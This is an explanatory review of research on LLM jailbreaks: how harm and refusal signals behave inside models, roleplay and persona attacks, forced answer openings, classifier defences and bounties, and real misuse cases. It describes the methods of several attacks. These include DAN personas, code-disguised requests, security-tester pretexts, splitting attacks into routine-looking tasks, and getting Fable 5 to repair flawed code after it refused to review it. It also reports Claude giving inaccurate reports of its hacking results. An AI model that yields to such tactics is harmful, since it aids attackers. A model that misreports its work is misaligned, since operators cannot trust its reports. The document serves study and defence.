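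Earlier evidence had suggested that jailbreaks keep the model from recognizing harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm reading by the end of the instruction in most of the models tested, with the largest drop in Vicuna 13B and a much smaller one in MPT 7B. However, the paper checked its harm direction by showing that adding this direction caused refusals, and a refusal direction would pass the same test. Some of the apparent loss of harm recognition may therefore have been a loss of the refusal signal.

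### Different attacks, different signals

Another possible reason for the disagreement is that attacks work in different ways. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with directions based on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The two directions were similar in the middle layers of Llama but nearly at right angles in the late ones, where the researchers compared three kinds of successful attack:

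| Attack | Form | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Harm signal in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | "Do Anything Now" persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request repeatedly | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Computer code hides the request | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN's pattern is roughly what one would expect from competing objectives, and CodeAttack's from mismatched generalization. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Perhaps refusal depends on both signals, or the refusal direction doesn't capture everything that affects refusal. Either way, PAIR doesn't fit the researchers' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

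The last column is measured over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Models that had not detected harm in the request often detected it in their own answer as they wrote, but by then they were already complying.

Chua and colleagues tested their explanation by training the models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both in the prompt and in the answer. Across four types of attack, the average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Llama refused also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. RepBend, a rival method, lowered the attack success rate on Llama to 7.8%, but the model refused 88% of those harmless requests.

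The defence helped least against CodeAttack, whose success rate on Llama fell from 35% to 29%. This supports the explanation, because linking two signals can't help much when an attack suppresses both. The researchers did not try adaptive attacks, though, and someone who knew about the defence could look for other prompts that suppress both signals.

### Where roleplay weakens the link

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed requests from two standard test sets inside four professional roleplay scenarios, such as a military intelligence briefing or a historical case analysis. For each harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, making it less likely that subject matter alone would explain any difference in activations. The four models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful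 requests, depending on the model and test set, but at most 10.4% of those placed in a scenario.

The researchers then measured how much of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained under roleplay:

share remaining = (contrast under roleplay · plain contrast) ÷ (length of plain contrast)²

If the plain contrast is (3, 4) and roleplay shrinks it to (0.6, 0.3), the share remaining is (1.8 + 1.2) ÷ 25 = 0.12. On one test set, when roleplay made the model comply with a request it had otherwise refused, 0.75 to 0.80 of the contrast remained at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the formatting tokens just before the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a weakening of the "safety relay", the link between detecting harm and refusing.

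When the model still refused under roleplay, the share before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. So roleplay removed most of the contrast even when it failed as a jailbreak, and the difference between success and failure was fairly small. One flaw in the comparison is that the plain prompts came with a short system message and the roleplay prompts did not. But Gemma showed the same pattern, and it had no system message in either condition because it doesn't accept them.

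The team also measured how much each part of the roleplay prompts contributed. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions about the task and format raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points on average, and adding those instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12. This suggests that the persona contributes less to a roleplay jailbreak than the scenario or the instructions, at least when the persona is a professional and not an AI without rules.

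Refusals changed when the activations just before the answer were edited, even though the prompt stayed the same, so these activations influence the outcome. But the edits also affected harmless requests. Reversing the effect of the scenario raised the refusal rate on these requests by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 points for Gemma.

### Drift away from the assistant character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model moves from the helpful assistant character it learns in training. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the default assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, closely matched the main way the characters differed from one another.

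Jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona likely to comply succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. The model usually still answered, but redirected the question towards something harmless.

To see whether drift leads to compliance, the researchers had Qwen answer an innocuous question in a role and then asked it something harmful. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often its second answer was harmful. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

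Models also drifted without any attack, especially in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. They stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and consistently answered harmful questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it was back in its usual range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. This is a little surprising given how well gradual escalation works, and it suggests that such attacks depend on more than a steady drift in character.

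Lu and colleagues then kept the reading from falling below its typical value for the assistant, which they call activation capping. On Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. A model's distance from its assistant character therefore seems to affect compliance, but many of the jailbreaks still worked with the cap.

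### Safety training in the first words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which came before most of these measurements, offers an explanation for why a model can register harm while writing an answer and still not stop. It argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Even base models became much safer when the researchers started their answers with a refusal. The rate of harmful answers from the Llama 2 base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

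To locate the effect of training, they gave a chat model and its base model the same harmful answers and compared how each would continue at every position. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

divergence = sum over possible next tokens of p(chat) × ln[p(chat) ÷ p(base)]

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one for refusing and one for complying. At the first position, the chat model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model gives 50% and 50% and the base model 40% and 60%, so the divergence is only about 0.02 and the chat model again behaves almost like the base model. Qi and colleagues found this general pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma, with much higher divergence in the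 first few tokens than later.

They attribute it to the training examples. People don't naturally write answers that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. A model that reliably opens with a refusal also rarely produces harmful openings, so training has few of them to penalise. This would explain why dictated openings work, and why the harm signal that Chua and colleagues found in the answer came too late.

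Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied a more direct form of this attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer instead of asking for a particular opening. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reduced refusals from 100% to 3%. Across four small models, the prompts that got harmful answers scored 0.91 to 0.98 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, but Kwon points out that the attack can't change this reading because the model computes it before the forced words appear. In a more informative test, Kwon added the harm signal back during the answer. Adding it throughout a short stretch restored refusals in 42% of cases. Adding it in only the first half of that stretch restored just as many, while adding it in only the second half restored 6%.

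Kwon also found that a base model with no safety training depended on the forced words in much the same way. The attack may therefore work mostly because models generally tend to continue a text consistently, rather than because something specifically disables their safety behavior.

### Attempts to go deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect of safety training with 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, forced openings of 5 to 40 tokens succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat only 3% to 5% of the time, down from 42% to 57%. The model's general quality barely changed. Attacks using computer-generated strings also succeeded less often, but still worked 18% of the time on the same requests.

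The problem has persisted in some later models. *SafeSteer* (2026) found that the safeguards of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were still concentrated in the first few tokens of its answers. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traced the problem to the pull towards consistency that Kwon measured, and recommended training models to recover at whatever point in an answer they detect harm.

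Two recent methods make the model reason about safety before it commits to a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the effect of training near the start of the response, but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment that leads to a decision. The divergence is highest around the decision and fades afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high divergence throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, and low divergence on general ones. But high divergence shows only that training changed what the model writes, so it is weaker evidence of safety than the lower attack success rates Qi and colleagues measured.

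### How far the readings can be trusted

A direction may reflect the style of the prompts used to find it as well as their harmfulness. Kwon tested this on a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The probe gave an average score of 0.21 to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, so it wasn't just responding to alarming words. But it scored harmful requests from another test set at 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the set it was trained on. Training the probe on a mixture of sources helped it catch more harmful requests, but raised its false positive rate on the dangerous-sounding questions from 12% to 64%.

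Most of these models are also small by current standards, because outside researchers need open weights and enough computing power to run many experiments. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama was not a leading model when Lu and colleagues used it. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen.

Companies can measure the internals of their own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes Google built for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes took little compute to run, but those trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and jailbreaks remained only partly solved. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses training labels from an AI judge and does not establish whether its probes would work on other deployed systems. Both projects aim to detect misuse, so they provide less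 evidence about why refusals fail.

Few of the measurements involve attacks written by ordinary users. DAN is the main exception. Researchers or programs produced most of the other attacks, and Lu and colleagues used AI models to play the users in their longer conversations. Real chat logs would be fairly easy to study in the same way. Lu and colleagues already measured activations on 18,777 answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only to see how much of the variation in ordinary chat their personas could explain.

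## Using observed attacks to train better defences

A developer can turn a jailbreak into training data without knowing what happened inside the model. It is harder to train the model to also resist the next attack, which may look quite different.

### The repair cycle

Suppose a chatbot is instructed to keep the password "marigold" secret, and its developer finds seven conversations in which it revealed the password in a bedtime story. The developer first resends each request perhaps 20 times to measure how often the attack works, so that they can compare the repaired version with the original.

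Next, the developer has a language model write hundreds of variants, in which the gatekeeper becomes a pirate or the story becomes a play, and pairs each with a suitable refusal. The developer also adds similar but harmless requests, such as ones for stories about gatekeepers who guard no real secret, and pairs these with good stories. Otherwise the chatbot might learn to refuse bedtime stories in general.

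The developer then trains either the chatbot or a separate safety classifier on these examples, and tests the result on ordinary requests and on attacks left out of the training. If both tests go well, the developer releases the new version and watches for attacks that still get through and harmless requests that are now blocked. Either kind of failure starts the cycle again. In 2026, for example, Anthropic trained an improved classifier for Claude Fable 5 after researchers reported a way past the old one.

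Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a leading chatbot's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining the model is slow and expensive, while a developer can update a small classifier every week. Anthropic also preferred classifiers because, in its early experiments, training a model on successful attacks did not reliably help it resist attacks in new settings, for example when the training examples were ordinary text and the new attacks involved code.

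### Training a chatbot on tactics from chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an unusually large public attempt to train a chatbot on users' own tactics. The researchers took about 17,000 prompts from the chat logs in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Each prompt came from a conversation that a moderation filter had flagged and got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 examples, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.

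Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each, and filters discarded rewrites that had lost the harmful purpose. The finished dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples of four types. About 50,000 are plain harmful requests, 50,000 are plain harmless requests that sound dangerous, 83,000 are disguised harmful requests, and 79,000 are harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

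The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 of each type. For comparison, they trained the same model on an existing mix of data that already contained some refusals, and on parts of the new dataset:

| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests answered | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | "Do Anything Now" prompts that worked | Harmless look-alikes refused |
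|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing mix | 20.8% | 60.4% | 49.7% | 1.6% |
| All four new types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

With all four types, the model became much safer and no more likely to refuse the harmless look-alikes. That test had only 250 prompts, so 1.6% is four refusals, but the model also refused slightly fewer questions in a separate set that sound dangerous but are harmless (8.8%, compared with 9.6% with the existing mix). Scores for general helpfulness hardly changed.

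The "Do Anything Now" prompts provide the best evidence on whether the training generalises, because the WildJailbreak attacks in the test came from the same process as the training data. About one in seven "Do Anything Now" prompts still worked. Attacks that use unfamiliar tactics may succeed more often, since the logs include conversations from the same period as these prompts and probably contain some of the same tactics.

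Training on harmful requests alone made the model refuse over half of the harmless look-alikes. This training stopped nearly every WildJailbreak attack but worked less well against the "Do Anything Now" prompts than training on all four types. Perhaps the model had learned to treat the style of its training attacks as the sign of a jailbreak. It would then refuse almost anything in that style, even harmless requests, and stop far fewer attacks in other styles. If so, harmless examples keep a model usable and also help it learn what makes a request harmful.

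Training on plain requests barely helped with disguised ones, roughly as Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization predicts. A model trained only on disguised requests resisted most jailbreaks but still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests.

### Patching from a single example

A developer facing a new jailbreak may have only a few examples of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer can defend a model using so few examples. For each of six known attack strategies, they used a language model to generate up to 1,000 variants from the observed examples. They then tried five ways of using the variants to protect three chat models, each with a classifier checking its input.

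Retraining the classifier worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions. If half of the attacks in each group had worked before, only 0.2% of those of the same kind and 3.2% of the altered versions would still work.

Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", but each was a variation on a strategy the classifier had just learned to block. For example, one used a different cipher. The experiment shows that a patch can block close variants of an attack, but gives little evidence about whether it can block attacks that work in a new way.

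Attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average when the researchers simply repeated the one observed example, compared with about 1.3% when they generated 1,000 variants of it. Results also depended on the type of defence. Automatically written text-matching rules stopped most attacks of the familiar kind but did much worse on the altered ones. Typos exposed a similar weakness in the safeguard that OpenAI apparently added to GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

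The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more ordinary requests than the original. But its harmless training examples and the test requests both came from WildChat, so the increase might be larger on other traffic.

### Attacks that change from month to month

Piet and colleagues studied what happens when a developer stops updating a detector. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection behind *Do Anything Now*, after much relabelling. Many entries labelled as jailbreaks in that collection were long role-plays for getting explicit content, and a user couldn't combine them with just any harmful question.

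A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers largely prevented this slow decline by retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the one that was never retrained missed about 4%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better.

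Retraining a detector on its own labels works only while new attacks resemble old ones. If the detector confidently labels a new kind of jailbreak as harmless, retraining reinforces the mistake. The method also needs enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector retrained on its own labels missed 2.7% of jailbreaks even with a looser threshold, compared with 0.2% for a version that kept receiving human labels.

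The dataset probably makes the problem look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website that listed 76 suitable prompts. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts a day, favouring popular and rising ones, and added a different harmful question to each. Many of the "new" attacks each week were therefore old prompts with new questions. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector.

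The detector did badly on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, catching only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. The researchers had more success with a second method, which ignores what a prompt looks like. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful question with ten others and checks how many different kinds of harm the model now helps with. If there are at least five, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak.

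This method caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks, but it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts and works only after the model has given a harmful answer. It is more useful for finding new attacks to train on than for blocking them. It would also miss the gatekeeper story if that story worked only for passwords, because it is designed to find universal jailbreaks.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

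Anthropic builds its Constitutional Classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content rather than a collection of attacks. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Other programs translate and reword them or put them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Observed attacks therefore shape the form of the training examples, but their subject matter comes from the list, so the company can cover a new danger by adding it to the list.

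In the original 2025 design, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the answer. The second updated its score with every token and could stop the answer partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level, but many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced answers so long that they were bound to contain some of the expected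 terms.

Anthropic still paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype was unusable because it blocked about 44% of real traffic. For the updated version, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of permitted content and used a smaller model, and running that model added 23.7% to the cost of the chatbot. This version stopped nearly all the computer-generated attacks in its tests, even though they used disguises absent from its training data, so the repair generalised to some extent. The well-known 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals is for a version that covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic used the same method for the wider range of weapons in the bounty, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

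In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model protected by the classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Harmless requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks on a real service, so even a very accurate classifier can make more mistakes than correct blocks. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier detects 99% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest:

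harmful requests caught = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

harmless requests blocked = 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999

Only 990 of the 10,989 blocked requests (about 9%) are harmful, so a company that closed an account after every block would usually be acting on a harmless request.

Better detection would hardly change this. A classifier that detected every harmful request would catch only ten more and still raise 9,999 false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would cut false alarms to about 1,000, and roughly half of all blocks would then be correct. For this reason, researchers usually fix a low false alarm rate before they compare how many attacks different classifiers catch.

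At this scale, the prototype in Anthropic's bounty would have blocked about 4.4 million requests. An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 38,000 more blocked requests, which is a small percentage but still a lot of people. Anthropic found that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affects chemists and students more than people who want help with a cover letter.

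A developer can also use the repair cycle to reduce false alarms. For Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new data. It then checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research while allowing ordinary work more often.

### The 2026 successor

In January 2026 Anthropic published an improved design, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had shown that attackers could make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. The company therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation. This "exchange classifier" was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run.

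Anthropic then split the work into two stages. The first stage uses little compute and checks all traffic, passing anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. Since a false alarm in the first stage only triggers another check, that stage can be oversensitive. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the chatbot's own activations, which the chatbot has to compute anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes from the exchange classifier.

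Anthropic offered bounties for attacks on each version. It counted a high-risk flaw whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
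| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and clear. Most of the reduction in refusals, however, seems to come from calibration and other changes. Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but its own reconstruction of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence that the final version is more robust than the others is fairly thin, because it rests on finding a single flaw in 198,000 attempts. If that version were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, the expected number of flaws would be 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The three newer versions together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and the answer together helps. However, the questions and the rewards changed between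 some of the tests.

Bounty participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants also found none for the two-stage version without the probe, but expert testers outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty without a winner therefore shows only that its participants didn't succeed in the time they spent.

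### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can study any of these repairs and change their approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The defences included both models trained on known attacks and separate filters, so the result is relevant to each kind of repair, although several were meant to stop prompt injection.

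This is a serious problem for the more optimistic results, because *WildTeaming at Scale*, Peng and colleagues and Piet and colleagues all tested their repairs on attacks that nobody had designed to beat them. Their figures show how well a repair holds if attackers carry on much as before. That is useful, since many users copy prompts from one another, but it is little help in predicting how well a repair would hold against a determined attacker.

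*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test Constitutional Classifiers among its 12 defences. But the bounties tested the classifiers against people who could adapt, and in the first bounty Anthropic told participants how the system worked. The classifiers held up much better than the 12 defences, but attackers in the public demonstration and the expert testing still found universal jailbreaks.

Defenders reply that a breakable defence can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether a defence could fail, and did not measure how much a real attacker would have to spend. They also accept that filters, though limited, help stop less sophisticated attacks. Anthropic argues that the few jailbreaks that get past its classifiers take far more effort to find.

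How much more is hard to say. Finding the one high-risk flaw in the final 2026 version took 30 hours. Four attacks on the 2025 design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the attackers' own estimates. Someone serious about building a weapon could put in that much time. But these figures leave out everyone who tried and failed, and most criminals are probably less skilled at this than the people who win bounties.

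The number of attempts also makes attackers easier to detect. Participants attacked the final version about 114 times an hour on average, so 30 hours at that pace comes to more than 3,000 attempts. A company that monitors accounts for repeated classifier triggers has a good chance of noticing, and it can update the classifiers before the attacker succeeds. In the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and gave participants an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. But a careful attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts or do much of the work on another model.

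Anthropic also argues that a dangerous project has many steps, and a defence needs to stop only some of them. In a simplified model, the company assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance, the best participant's result in the first bounty, of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation is weak because it assumes the steps are independent, when an attacker who gets past the first step with a universal jailbreak will probably get past the others too.

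Peng and colleagues are fairly cautious about when quick repairs are enough. These repairs work best when the people who find jailbreaks report them, and when either each failure does little damage or an attacker needs the jailbroken model for a long time. If a single answer could cause great harm, a patch made the next day would come too late.

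## Case records from companies, governments and journalists

A tester who finds a jailbreak can show that it worked once, but the company that runs the model can also see what a user tried before a jailbreak, what they asked for next and whether other accounts were doing the same thing. Most of these records are private, so outsiders know them mainly from the cases that companies, officials and journalists choose to describe.

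### What a company can see

Suppose a chatbot guards the password "marigold", and a researcher searching its public logs finds a request for a bedtime story about a gatekeeper. The researcher can't tell from that conversation alone whether the user was a parent or an attacker. But the company can see that the same account had asked for the password directly six times that morning and, after getting the story, asked for nine more stories about other secrets.

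A company can review past conversations for jailbreaks only if it keeps them. Anthropic requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this rule has a real downside for its dealings with customers.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and users would object to having theirs read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to address both problems. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, and an algorithm groups similar descriptions. A model then names and summarises each group, with instructions to leave out private details, and the system drops groups that contain too few users. Analysts see a map of topics instead of the conversations. When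 the researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

In 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, but the pattern across accounts did. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups of conversations with the output of its safety classifiers, and found that the classifiers sometimes missed harmful material in translation requests and raised false alarms about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

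Clio's privacy protection also limits what it can find. Its minimum group size filters out rare events, such as a new jailbreak that one person uses from one account. Companies therefore also rely on classifiers that flag individual conversations, investigators who follow suspicious accounts, and tips. None of these methods shows what a user does with an answer after leaving the chat, or what the same person asks another company's model.

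### Misuse that companies have reported

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports on malicious users they have caught. The best-known case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each attack.

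The operators combined two familiar forms of manipulation. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences, and they split each attack into small technical tasks that looked routine without the wider context. Claude's refusals did not stop them. Anthropic noticed the activity because of its duration and volume, and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and warning the targets.

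How much the jailbreak helped the attackers is less clear. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other defenders could have used to confirm the account or look for the same group.

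The other companies' reports describe similar pretexts. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's threat intelligence team, describes a China-linked user whom Gemini refused at first but gave useful answers after the user claimed to be playing in a hacking competition. An Iranian group posed as students. While asking for help with a program, it pasted in code containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the operation. A contest or forum would not have produced that evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals whose direct requests for malicious code its models refused. The criminals asked for harmless-looking components instead and assembled them themselves. OpenAI had by then disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and said that most were using AI to speed up old methods.

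Much misuse needs no jailbreak. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an influence operation for commercial clients that Anthropic reported in September 2026. The operation used Claude to write articles for around 70 fake news outlets, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles. A request for a news article looks the same whether the outlet is real or fake, so a model could refuse every obviously harmful request and still be useful to such an operation.

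Threat reports are good evidence that a trick has worked for real attackers but poor evidence of how common it is, because companies report only what they detect and choose to publish. Posing as a security tester may appear in them so often partly because it leads to long, conspicuous operations.

### Claude Fable 5 and the export ban

The fullest public record of a single jailbreak concerns Fable 5, which Anthropic built on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers meant to block the most dangerous of those abilities.

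| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
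| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak within days of the release and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government learned of it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

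According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. The formal order, which arrived soon after 5 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

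### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

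Moussouris does not consider this a jailbreak. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and in her view no developer could block that behaviour without making the model worse at defence. But the request produced an answer that the safeguards had withheld when the researchers worded it differently. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

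### Two readings of one jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's side in a post. He wrote that the jailbreak had got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused." ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Sacks found it hard to see how a company that had called Mythos a cyberweapon could dismiss a way of operating it as not serious. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

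Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and the flaws were minor. It had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and no one had found a universal jailbreak. It also said that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a rule requiring recalls for any such jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

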